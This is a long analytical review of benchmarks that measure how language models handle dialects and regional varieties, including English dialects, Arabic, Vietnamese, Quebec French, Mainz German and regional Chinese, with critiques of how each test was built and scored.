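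In one programming test, the dialect scores were higher than the standard English ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, solved 86.9 percent of the Chicano English problems and 74.2 percent of the standard ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar reversal. When it answered directly, it did about equally well in standard English (85.9 percent) and AAE (85.3 percent), but step-by-step reasoning lowered only the standard score, to 74.3 percent. The reversal therefore seems to come from a problem with the standard run rather than any advantage of the dialect.

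Gupta and colleagues also removed translations that were very similar to the original. This makes the test harder and gives it more dialect features, but it overstates the gap for an average user because it excludes questions dialect speakers ask that look the same in the standard variety.

Using GPT-4o as the translator can bias the result in the opposite direction. GPT-4o can only write dialect features it has learned, and it is also one of the models being tested. A construction or local word it hasn't learned might well cause it to fail, but such a feature can't appear in a question GPT-4o wrote. Models with similar training data are likely to have the same gaps.

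### Trans-EnV and the 46.3 percent drop

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues combined eWAVE, a catalogue of dialect features, with language models. For each of 18 English dialects, they selected the features rated most common there. GPT-4 wrote instructions for applying each feature, starting with a check that the sentence allows it. Following these instructions, Gemma 2 27B applied the features one at a time, and Llama 3.3 70B rejected any change that altered the meaning. In one mathematics problem, "66 fish" became "66 fishs", and then "There are" became "There's". Lee and colleagues also imitated 20 kinds of learner English, covering ten native languages at two skill levels. They tested seven models on six benchmarks.

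The study's most quoted result, a drop of up to 46.3 percent, is in percentage points and comes from learner English rather than dialects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1 on the original version of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and averaged 44.8 across versions in ten kinds of basic learner English. Averaged across the 18 dialects, the largest drop was 12.5 points. Drops in individual dialects could be larger, and the same model lost 22.8 points in Newfoundland English. Across all models and dialects, the average loss was 1.3 points on tests of knowledge and 4.7 on tests of reasoning.

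Even the 46.3-point drop probably overstates how badly the model understands learner English. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, so random guessing would score about 50. Gemini scored 44.8, which a failure to understand the questions can't explain on its own. Rewriting the questions may have left some without a correct answer, or the model may have declined to choose.

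Human checks suggest that the rewriting may have damaged some questions. Annotators examined 200 changes that the meaning checker had accepted and found that about one in six had altered the meaning. Each dialect feature added to a question is another chance to alter its meaning, and the WinoGrande questions received the most features, about three each. In another mathematics problem, Trans-EnV reduced a comparison between two people's cars to "Joe has twice many car Robert", which a careful human reader might also misinterpret. In a separate check, three graduate students judged 25 outputs from each of several rewriting models and approved 23 of Gemma's. Lee and colleagues chose these students for their knowledge of grammar, not because they spoke the dialects.

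One of EnDive's largest losses is on a test of the same type, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.7 percent in standard English and 54.8 percent in AAE. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", *it* means the trophy, but changing *big* to *small* makes it mean the suitcase. A slightly careless translation can reverse the correct answer while the answer key stays the same. Dialect speakers need to check both tests before anyone attributes the large gaps to dialect.

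Trans-EnV reports a case where a model scored higher in dialect than in standard English, which again suggests that the standard English score is faulty. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.4 in standard English but between 84.3 and 87.3 in each of the 18 dialects. It is unlikely that all 18 dialects made the test easier for the model.

### Vocabulary, spelling and speakers' judgments in DialectLLM

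*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza et al., 2026) criticizes methods that rely on eWAVE for producing exaggerated and old-fashioned dialect. It compares two Irish versions of a request for tips on organizing a linen closet. Trans-EnV kept *linen closet* but changed "Do you have" to "Thou have", which Irish annotators called archaic. DialectLLM used *hot press*, the usual Irish term, along with the spelling *organise* and the pronoun *ye*. Trans-EnV's version therefore has overly strange grammar, which widens the measured gap between standard and dialect performance, but also overly standard vocabulary, which narrows it.

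Oh and colleagues also traced some errors to instructions written by language models. One instruction was meant to replace the simple past with the present perfect, but its example also dropped *yesterday* from "She visited the museum yesterday." A model following it would then delete other expressions of time. If a question depends on when something happened, this removes information needed for the answer and creates a performance gap unrelated to dialect.

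DialectLLM covers nine national varieties: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for differences in words and spelling, and native linguists rated how common each one is. The linguists also re-rated the grammatical features in the eWAVE atlas, and their ratings matched the atlas's for only 34 percent of them. Language models then rewrote conversations according to the linguists' ratings. A user who says *youse* may not want an assistant to say it back, so the linguists judged separately which features an assistant should use in its replies. For some dialects, they rejected up to 90 percent of the features.

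Other native speakers compared DialectLLM's text with Trans-EnV's for six of the dialects and preferred DialectLLM's in about 99 percent of pairs. This is strong evidence that its text is more natural than Trans-EnV's, but the speakers didn't compare it with text that people had written.

The benchmark contains more than 50,000 conversations, and Oh and colleagues used it to test 17 models. In one task, the model must identify the user's dialect from the nine options, and a conversation that would be natural in several dialects has several correct answers. The best models answered correctly about 70 percent of the time. Canadian English was the hardest to identify, and no model reached 40 percent accuracy on it. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33 percent of the time and mistook it for American English 31 percent of the time.

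These scores don't measure whether answers are worse for some dialects. Failing to recognize a dialect can cause a mistake, for example when a British user asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear. But a model can solve the problem about Rosa's eggs without knowing where the user comes from. A test would also have to score the answers to show how often misidentifying a dialect makes them worse.

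A training experiment suggests that even carefully checked generated dialect has more regular clues than people's own writing. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on DialectLLM data. Its accuracy rose from about 30 to about 90 percent on the shortest generated conversations, but only from 38.9 to 58.3 percent on real texts from the International Corpus of English. The real texts are of different kinds, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

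### Feature density and an email assistant's work

A test's result can depend as much on its *feature density*, the number of dialect features it puts into each sentence, as on which features it uses. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) chose the highest density that Multi-VALUE allows. They rewrote requests to email assistants in four varieties of English, while the software kept names, times and addresses unchanged. In the first of three tests, the assistant answered 400 questions about emails. In the second, it had to call the right software tools in 50 conversations. The third had 90 email tasks, which counted as complete only if the mailbox and other records ended in the correct state.

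The table gives the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for the original requests and the change in points for each variety. An asterisk marks a result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

| Request | Questions about emails | Conversations with tools | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
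| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Dialect wording could therefore change whether the assistant did what the user asked, as well as whether it answered a question correctly. For the questions about emails, most of the drop in accuracy occurred after the search. The dialect versions lowered the share of searches that found the right email by 0.9 points on average, but the share of correct answers by 3.0 points.

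The evidence is weaker for individual varieties. Chen and colleagues don't correct for the 12 comparisons in the table. With the strictest common correction, the Indian English result would remain significant for questions about emails but be borderline for conversations. The drop for conversations was 14.7 points, but with only 50 conversations, it could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 25. Results also varied between models. In the conversations, Black South African English made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's score but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's by 18 points. A third model, Kimi K2.6, had no significant losses in any of the four varieties.

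The study also includes a control version of each request, with the sort of mistakes a learner might make. This version lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 1.8 points on the questions, 9.3 in the conversations and 4.1 on the email tasks. The four dialects together lowered the score more than the learner mistakes did only on the questions. In the other two tests, some or all of the dialect loss could come from unfamiliar wording in general.

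Chen and colleagues call their dialect condition "a deliberate worst case rather than an estimate of typical use", because the software applied every feature it could. They also kept only requests in which at least two documented features had changed, which excluded nearly standard ones. Both choices overstate the loss for an ordinary user. They automatically checked whether some of the other rewrites, such as indirect requests, sounded human, but did not run this check on the dialect ones. They found that indirect and formal wording mainly led the assistants to omit required actions rather than take wrong ones, but they did not analyze dialect requests this way.

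Running the same test at several densities would show how quickly performance falls as features are added, and a sample of real messages would show which density is typical. But at any density, the generated text will lack words and constructions that the rules don't include. In Korean, Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found that applying every available rule still produced text with fewer dialect markers than real speech, because the list of markers was too short. Lowering the density therefore reduces the overuse of features but doesn't add the missing ones, and no single correction can make the performance gap on generated text match the gap that speakers would experience. Measuring that gap requires at least some questions that speakers have written themselves.

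## Dialect tests translated by speakers

Speakers usually produce dialect test questions by translating an existing test. The existing test already has an answer key, and a model's scores on the standard and dialect versions can be compared. But a translation can change a question's meaning, or stay so close to the standard language that it hardly tests dialect.

### Keeping the answer fixed

Lin and colleagues built ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in AAE, by having speakers translate problems from standard English. One problem starts "John is raising money for a school trip", which a speaker rewrote as "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". In both versions the trip costs $300, the school pays half and John has $50, so he still needs $100. The translators had to keep every number, unit, name, equation and piece of code, since changing one could change the answer. They could change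 the grammar, vocabulary and spelling, and add fillers to make the text sound natural. If they were unsure about a passage, they left it unchanged.

Thirteen people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers translated the problems, and those who rewrote programming problems had a background in computer science. After one person rewrote a problem, another AAE speaker edited whatever sounded unnatural. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the new version kept the essential information. Finally, GPT-4o judged three times whether it was a valid paraphrase, and a person reviewed any problem that GPT-4o rejected all three times. Faulty versions went back to the speakers.

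Even so, some translation errors probably remained. In one problem, a man sells four fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. The AAE version then says that he sells five more boxes of gingerbread on Sunday than on Saturday "and 15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the stated difference of four. Lin and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure, because 15 is meant to be Sunday's total. But the word *more* supports GPT-4o's reading, so the translation is at least partly to blame. Having AAE speakers solve the rewritten problems would expose errors like this one.

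### Five Arabic dialects

Altakrori and colleagues used a similar procedure on a larger scale to build DialectalArabicMMLU. They chose 3,135 questions from a corrected subset of MMLU, covering 32 subjects, including anatomy, marketing and professional law. Translators put these into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. Including the MSA and English versions, the benchmark has 21,945 questions.

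Each dialect had a translator, a reviewer who accepted or rejected each translation, and an adjudicator who settled disagreements. The guidelines banned machine translation and called for text that reads like a conversation with a friend. Translators were not to invent words to make a sentence look dialectal, and were to accept a translation close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) if that was the natural way to say it.

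This rule prevents the exaggerated dialect that Oh and colleagues found in generated text, but it also allows questions that are almost standard. The Saudi version of the question about whether traits change with age is the MSA version without its first word, the question particle *hal*. The dialect appears only in the answer options, where "a little" is *shwayya* instead of *qalilan*.

To check quality, native speakers rated 32 questions per dialect on a scale from 1 to 5. About 5 percent of the translations contained inaccuracies. The average rating was between 4 ("good") and 5 ("very good") for almost every dialect, with Emirati just below at 3.94. Some Emirati translations used Saudi words, and some Syrian ones conveyed the general idea instead of the exact text, so both sets were revised again. The choice of translators may have contributed to the Emirati problem, since the Emirati team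 had three Palestinians living in the Emirates and no Emiratis. The Saudi team had three Syrians. Altakrori and colleagues say that everyone who worked on a dialect other than their own had lived in the relevant country for at least 13 years.

The table shows the average accuracy of 19 open models, which anyone can download. They are small by current standards, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both the dialect and MSA versions of the test, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

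| Variety | Word overlap with MSA | Average accuracy | Gap from MSA in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 62.8% | – |
| MSA | 1.00 | 51.9% | – |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 3.7 |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 6.9 |

All 19 models scored lower in every dialect than in MSA. The average over the five dialects was 47.7 percent, which is 8 percent lower than the MSA average in relative terms, or 16 percent lower after correcting for guessing. The drop from English to MSA was larger, at 10.9 points. For Moroccan Arabic, the models' average MSA score overstates their performance by 7 points, and their average English score overstates it by 18.

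Moroccan and Syrian share the fewest words with MSA and have the largest gaps. Saudi doesn't fit this pattern, since it shares the most words but has a larger gap than Emirati or Egyptian. Word overlap counts every changed word equally, although some matter much more than others for understanding a question. Each dialect also had different translators, so a difference of a point or two between dialects may come from the translators.

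The relative gap is smaller for Jais-2 70B, a larger model built for Arabic that Altakrori and colleagues added after their main analysis. It scored 70.7 percent in MSA and averaged 67.2 percent in the dialects. After correcting for guessing, the gap is 8 percent, half the figure for the smaller models. This is only one model, but it suggests that the averages in the table overstate the gap for stronger systems.

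Altakrori and colleagues also tried naming the dialect in the prompt, for example by adding "in the Egyptian dialect" to the line that introduces the questions. This lowered average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the dialect. Without two of Google's Gemma models, the average drop is about 1.2 points. Gemma 3 12B lost 16.3 points on the Syrian questions, although it was the best of the 19 models at identifying dialects. Naming the dialect can therefore lower accuracy even when the model has learned something about that dialect. But the study scored answers by the probability the model assigned to each option, so the effect might differ when a model writes out its answer.

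### Correcting a machine's translation

Translating thousands of questions by hand is slow, so *AraDiCE* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) used software for the first draft. Google Translate turned English tests into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and a second system, trained on examples of dialect translation, turned the MSA into Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. ArabicMMLU was already in MSA and needed only the second step. Then 32 speakers corrected about 45,000 items. One person worked on each item, and experts reviewed a random sample.

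A person correcting a machine-translated draft mainly changes what sounds wrong. The corrector may leave an MSA word that is acceptable in Egyptian, even though an Egyptian writing from scratch would have used a different one. This tends to make the text more standard and the dialect gap smaller. Mistranslations that the corrector misses widen the gap, because they make the dialect version harder to answer. Mousi and colleagues warn that machine translation can introduce biases that are hard to remove completely by editing.

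The size of either effect is unknown. AraDiCE and DialectalArabicMMLU contain different questions, so comparing their scores can't show how much the translation method matters. A direct test would have one group of speakers translate a set of MSA questions from scratch and another group correct machine translations of the same questions, then compare how well models answer each version.

The methods also differ less than they seem to, because the standard text could have influenced the translators' wording in both. Altakrori and colleagues' translators worked mainly from English but could consult an MSA translation. ReDial's translators saw the standard text already in the editing box, because Lin and colleagues wanted editing it to be easier than asking an AI assistant to rewrite it. Lin and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting.

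### Reasoning problems in African American English

ReDial's 1,216 problems come from seven English tests and cover programming, logic, mathematics and planning. A planning problem might list the steps of a fishing trip, how long each takes and which must come before others, then ask for the shortest possible total time.

The 13 models that Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024 solved an average of 59.7 percent of the problems in SAE and 52.9 percent in AAE. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 11.6 points, but this fell to 4.3 points when it was prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o solved 93 percent of the mathematics problems in both varieties. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering without being prompted to, scored 89.2 percent in SAE and 86.6 percent in AAE.

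Lin and colleagues also applied Multi-VALUE's AAE rules to the standard problems and tested five models on the results. Four of the five lost less accuracy on these versions than on the speakers' versions, even when the software inserted as many features as it could. Ziems and colleagues found the opposite for Indian English, where the generated text made the gap look larger.

The speakers changed more than dialect. In one programming problem, the AAE version includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?" and comments on each example, while the SAE version is a terse set of instructions. Some of the extra loss may come from this chatty style. AAE speakers might well write this way to a friend and more tersely to a programming assistant. Testing a chatty SAE version would show how much of the loss is due to style.

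In August 2026, Yang published a re-run with newer models. The new version has 1,200 problems, all multiple-choice, and asks for the answers to planning problems in seconds. Yang also removed duplicates and repaired errors, including a ReDial programming problem in which a function's name had replaced the word "sequence". Because of these changes, the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. The table gives average scores over the four kinds of problem when the models reasoned step by step.

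| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5's gap of 3.1 points is small compared with its score, but it means about a third more errors. Its results for each kind of problem imply that it got 117 of the 1,200 problems wrong in SAE and 154 in AAE. The difference is also too large to be plausibly due to chance. McNemar's test would give its weakest result if the model got no problem wrong in both versions, so that 271 problems were wrong in only one. Even then, the statistic would be 37² / 271, or about 5.1, above the usual threshold of 3.84, though this doesn't allow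 for the number of models tested.

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap between SAE and AAE. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 averaged 63.3 percent in SAE and 59.6 percent in AAE, a gap of 3.7 points. Reasoning raised both scores by about 28 points, mostly because the model could then solve the planning problems.

Differences in editing may account for part of these gaps. The corrections Yang describes in detail apply to the original standard English questions. One of ReDial's AAE examples has *tehn* for *then*, and if such typos remained only in the AAE versions, the test would partly measure the effect of typos. GPT-5.5 is also older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which Chen and colleagues tested on generated dialect, so these results don't show how newer models handle dialect written by speakers.

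### Six regions of Vietnam

Arabic dialects and AAE both differ greatly from their standard varieties. Standard Vietnamese is closely associated with northern speech, so a Vietnamese test can include some dialects close to the standard and others far from it. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions rewrite 400 standard items in their own dialects, producing 2,400 dialect versions. The tasks include identifying the emotion in a social media post, judging whether a statement follows from a news passage, and answering questions about a Wikipedia article or a literary text.

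The translators rewrote the posts, statements, questions and any answer options, but left the passages in Standard Vietnamese. This resembles a common situation in which someone asks a question in dialect and the answer is in a document written in the standard language. The table gives the average change in score for ten models.

| Region | Change in points |
|---|---|
| North | +0.4 |
| South | −1.8 |
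| Thanh Hoa | −2.2 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | −2.4 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | −4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | −6.2 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.8 points across all six regions, but that average does not represent users in either Hanoi or Hue. The largest losses were in finding answers in Wikipedia articles, where scores fell by 5.2 points on average and by 9.8 points for the dialects spoken from Quang Binh to Hue. GPT-4o, the strongest of the ten models, lost about one point on average. This is equivalent to four of the 400 items in each region, too few to distinguish from chance.

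Two features of the test could exaggerate the losses. Tran and colleagues used a list of regional words to select items whose wording was likely to vary, so ordinary questions would probably change less. Reviewers also judged that 6.5 percent of the rewrites did not preserve the meaning and that another 21.4 percent preserved it only partly. If the rewrites that did not preserve the meaning stayed in the test, they could explain the whole average loss. The models answered about 62 percent of the standard items correctly, so if they got all of those rewrites wrong, their average score would fall by about 4 points.

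The northern results don't rule this out. Northern rewrites went through the same checks and caused no loss, but they needed fewer changes, so translators had fewer chances to alter the meaning. Repeating the analysis with only the rewrites that both reviewers fully approved would show whether the regional differences remain.

### Exam questions and everyday dialect

People seldom ask exam questions in dialect. Mousi and colleagues considered this when choosing their tests, noting that Arabic speakers may not use dialect for questions about programming. DialectalArabicMMLU nevertheless includes college computer science and abstract algebra, and about a quarter of ReDial consists of programming problems. Such questions test whether a model can understand a problem worded in dialect, but they are a weaker measure of how well it answers the questions dialect speakers usually ask.

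Exam questions also contain many technical terms, which people learn at school in the standard language and keep when they speak dialect. Altakrori and colleagues compared the word overlap between each dialect and MSA in their exam questions with the overlap in an earlier study of travel phrases. Saudi Arabic was the closest of the five dialects to MSA in the exam questions but much further from it in the travel phrases. But Moroccan changed in the opposite direction, so technical vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

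Translated questions that barely differ from the standard versions shrink the measured gap. Suppose a third of the questions are nearly identical in both versions, and a model does equally well on both. If the gap on the whole test is 4 points, it must be 6 points on the other two thirds. The 4-point figure is right for a student whose own questions are as close to the standard as those in the test, but it is probably too low for someone asking about a quarrel with a neighbor in everyday words. Instead of removing the nearly standard questions, as Gupta and colleagues did, testers could keep them and report the gap separately for questions with few, some and many changed words.

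Another limit is that each question usually has only one translation, in one person's spelling. DialectalArabicMMLU lets translators spell as they normally do. For example, Egyptians can write the future-tense prefix with either of two letters. A model might recognize one spelling and not the other, but the test includes only the one the translator used. Translators may also differ from other speakers of their dialect. Of ReDial's 13 translators, 11 gave details about themselves. All 11 were between 23 and 35 and had a university degree, and nine were men.

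If a second person independently translated a few hundred of the same questions, the results would show how much the choice of translator affects scores. If a model's scores on two Syrian translations differed by 2 points, a 1.6-point difference between the Saudi and Emirati versions would be weak evidence that the model handles one dialect better than the other.

Multiple-choice answers also make a test less like ordinary use, since people don't normally give an assistant four options with their question. *Beyond MCQ* (Bhatti and Alam) translates multiple-choice questions from MSA into several dialects and removes the options, so the model has to write its own answer. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues) uses conversations from 13 Arabic-speaking countries, in both MSA and dialect. Both tests cover local culture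 instead of school subjects, which is closer to what people discuss in dialect.

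## Local words and idioms that a translated test leaves out

A translated test can only contain what the original test mentions. In Singapore, the *karung guni* man goes around collecting old appliances and other unwanted things. An American exam question would not normally mention him, so its Singaporean version wouldn't either. A model could score equally well on both versions and still not understand a neighbor who says that the *karung guni* man has arrived.

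A translated test can miss local idioms as easily as local words. In Quebec, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", means "brace yourself for what is coming". People in France say *attache ta ceinture*, "fasten your seat belt". A translator could use the Quebec idiom only if the original question told someone to brace themselves, and even then might choose plainer words.

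To test local words and idioms that translation misses, researchers have to start from the dialect, using dictionaries, collections of idioms or questions that local people write. The resulting test questions often can't be paired with equivalent standard-language questions for comparison, because some dialect words have no standard counterpart.

### Dialect words with a standard counterpart

Many dialect words have a standard counterpart, so a test can still compare the two. *Make Every Letter Count* (Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues, 2025) presents DiaLemma, a method for finding such pairs without an existing dictionary, and applies it to the Bavarian Wikipedia. For each German word, software lists the Bavarian words that differ from it by the fewest letters. Turning *Wecker* ("alarm clock") into *Wecka*, for example, takes two changes. Native speakers then identify the real matches and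 their inflected forms, and both go into the dictionary. The method suits words that differ mainly in spelling. It would be unlikely to pair *Schimmes*, a word for hunger in the dialect of Mainz, with Standard German *Hunger*, because they look so different.

Dictionaries also supply pairs of dialect and standard words that look nothing alike. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *DialectGen* to test programs that generate images or videos from a written request. They collected 1,126 words from five English dialects and removed those without an equivalent in Standard American English. GPT-4o wrote requests containing the standard words, and the researchers swapped in the dialect ones, so that "brand new sneakers" became "brand new kicks". They kept a pair of requests only if two speakers of the dialect agreed that both meant the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous.

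A single dialect word in a request was often enough to make image generators draw the wrong thing. People rated how well each image matched the standard English version of the request. For short requests, ratings fell by 20 to 48 percent, depending on the model. For longer requests, which gave the models more context, they fell by 7 to 33 percent. Familiar words with a second meaning in a dialect caused errors even when the context was clear. For example, DALL-E Mini did not draw a man in a car when given "a man driving his whip", although "whip" means "car" in African American English (AAE).

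Dialect grammar, by contrast, made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues tested three image generators on 300 standard requests rewritten with Multi-VALUE's grammatical rules for AAE. The grammar lowered their scores by 0.7 to 1.5 percent, while replacing one word with a dialect word lowered them by 23 to 31 percent. A test that changed only grammar would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss. This contrast may not hold for models that answer in text, because image generators tend to treat a request as a loose collection of words, and these requests described simple scenes that stay the same when the grammar changes.

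Rewriting requests in standard English helped only partly, because the rewriting model also has to know the dialect word. When GPT-5 rewrote the requests for one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average dialect score rose from 57.8 to 64.6, about a third of the way to the standard score of 77.9. One rewriting model treated *matha*, an Indian English word for a monastery, as a misspelling and produced a request for "a photo of the math". Another request described a student "feeling blur", which means confused in Singapore, and the rewritten version described a blurry student.

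### Idioms in Quebec and France

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of idioms, covering 111 models. It uses 4,633 Quebec expressions, mostly from two dictionaries, and 4,938 expressions from metropolitan French, the standard variety of France. It also includes a smaller test of 171 Quebec words. For each expression, a model has to choose the right definition from ten. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the nine wrong definitions for each expression, software rejected those too similar to the correct one, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

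Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the metropolitan French expressions, 10 did significantly better on the Quebec ones, and 28 showed no significant difference. Nearly all of the 10 scored below 20 percent on the Quebec expressions and even lower on the metropolitan ones, so their results don't indicate skill in Quebec French. The exception was a reasoning version of Qwen3, which scored 64 percent on the Quebec expressions and 56 percent on the metropolitan ones.

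The table shows how much the gap varied.

| Model | Metropolitan French | Quebec French | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3% | 90.1% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 99.1% | 80.7% | 18.4 |
| Qwen3 14B (base version) | 84.7% | 57.4% | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.1% | 6.7% | 46.4 |
| Chocolatine 2 14B | 72.1% | 11.3% | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B (base version) | 0.4% | 2.2% | −1.8 |

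Gemini 3 Pro had the highest metropolitan French score of all 111 models but came 27th on the Quebec expressions. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90.7 percent on them, so a fault in the newer model's run may explain some of the drop. Chocolatine 2, a model specialized in French, did little better than guessing on the Quebec expressions. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest this is because its specialized training used English texts machine-translated into metropolitan French.

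Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap on AAE problems, but it seems to help little when a model doesn't know an expression. DeepSeek's chat model scored 83.9 percent on the Quebec expressions, and its reasoning model scored 85.0 percent. Grok 4 Fast did slightly better without reasoning, scoring 84.8 percent compared with 83.1 percent with it.

The high scores may be inflated. The expressions and their definitions come from published sources, some of them online, so models may have seen them in training. Models related to GPT-4o mini may also more easily recognize the wrong definitions it wrote.

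### How a score can fall below chance

Someone guessing among ten definitions should get about 10 percent right. Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that over 40 percent of the models did worse than guessing on Quebec idioms, because training on standard French biased them toward wrong answers. But in their detailed results, only 40 of the 111 models, or 36 percent, fell below the guessing score on at least one of the two Quebec tests, and 28 did so on the 4,633 expressions alone.

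Most of these 28 models were probably just guessing. With this many questions, guessing usually gives a score between 9.1 and 10.9 percent, and 19 of the 28 scored between 9.2 percent and the baseline of 9.93 percent, which came from a single random run. The 171-word test is more misleading still, because its random run happened to get 12.3 percent right. A model that scored 11 percent on it counted as worse than chance, although it beat the expected 10 percent.

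A score of 2 or 4 percent needs another explanation. The model may consistently choose a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recognizes 5 percent of the idioms, chooses an incorrect literal reading for 60 percent and picks at random for the other 35 percent. With a one-in-ten chance of picking correctly, it will score 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 percent. The model may also fail to answer in the required form. The instructions number the definitions from zero, so a model that counts from one will give the wrong number even when it has identified the right definition.

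The three models that scored lowest on Quebec expressions scored even lower on metropolitan ones. Interference from standard French can't explain that, and a problem with the format of their answers is more likely. Interference is a better explanation for GPT-OSS 20B, because it answered about half of the metropolitan questions correctly under nearly identical instructions. Counting invalid answers and checking which wrong definitions each model chose would help distinguish between these explanations.

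### Defining and producing the words of Mainz

In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain 2,351 words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. Explaining a word unaided is harder than choosing among definitions. Some of the words are easy to guess wrong from their parts. *Aaweiderworschd*, for example, combines "worker" and "sausage" but means a pickled cucumber.

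Twelve open models had to write Standard German definitions for 1,851 of the dialect words. They got 4.2 percent right on average, and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.3 percent. The same models averaged 86.9 percent on English words. When they had to produce the dialect word from its definition, they averaged 0.6 percent, and the best score was 1.5 percent. Their average on the same task in English was 58.8 percent.

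Llama 3.3 70B also graded the definitions, including its own, by deciding whether each matched the dictionary. Bui and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand. All 50 rejections were correct, as were 92 percent of the 50 acceptances, so the grader accepted slightly too many answers. But 50 rejections is a small sample for a test on which nearly every answer fails. Even if about 6 percent of all rejections were wrong, a sample of 50 could contain none of them. The best model's true accuracy could then be about 11 percent, almost double the reported score but still very far from the English result.

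The scores for producing words are harder to interpret because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the dictionary's spelling exactly. Speakers write the name of their city as both *Meenz* and *Määnz*, so a model could produce the right word and get no credit.

Llama's accuracy at defining words rose significantly, from 6.3 to 9.2 percent, when it was shown 50 dictionary entries spelled similarly to the word in question. Some meanings can evidently be worked out from regular sound changes, but most can't. The test shows that the models lack much of the dialect's traditional vocabulary, but not how often they would misunderstand a message from someone in Mainz today. The city has fewer and fewer native speakers of the dialect, which has been losing its distinctive words for decades, so some residents might also do badly on a test based on a 1966 dictionary.

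### Language or local knowledge

The main objection to such tests is that they mix knowledge of a dialect with knowledge of a place. Someone might understand every word of a sentence about subsidized housing in Hong Kong and still not know that buyers enter a lottery. Translated questions largely avoid this problem, because both versions require the same facts.

The questions for one region may also be harder than those for another. The French study drew mainly on a book of the 1,001 favorite expressions of the French for its metropolitan test, and on a general dictionary of Quebec expressions for its Quebec test. If the dictionary has more rare entries, people in Quebec would also score lower on their test than people in France would on theirs. Beauchemin and colleagues therefore plan to test people. Until they do, the size of the French gap remains uncertain, but the differences between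 models on the Quebec test are still informative.

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tests understanding of local Chinese expressions and includes human scores. Native speakers from five regions wrote its 2,607 multiple-choice questions, and three linguists checked them. Each question gives a remark and several replies, and asks which replies show that the person replying has understood the remark, or misunderstood it. In one remark from Taiwan, old Zhang has recently become very fond of "dry swimming", which means playing mahjong. In a Singaporean or Malaysian coffee shop, a cup of "kick ball" is the chocolate drink Milo. More than one reply can be correct, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct replies and no others, so guessing would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

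The table compares the average of 11 models, and the best model in each region, with the human scores.

| Region | Average of 11 models | Best model | People | People minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 22.5 |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 23.9 |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 85.6% | 27.5 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 42.1 |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 79.5% | 48.0 |

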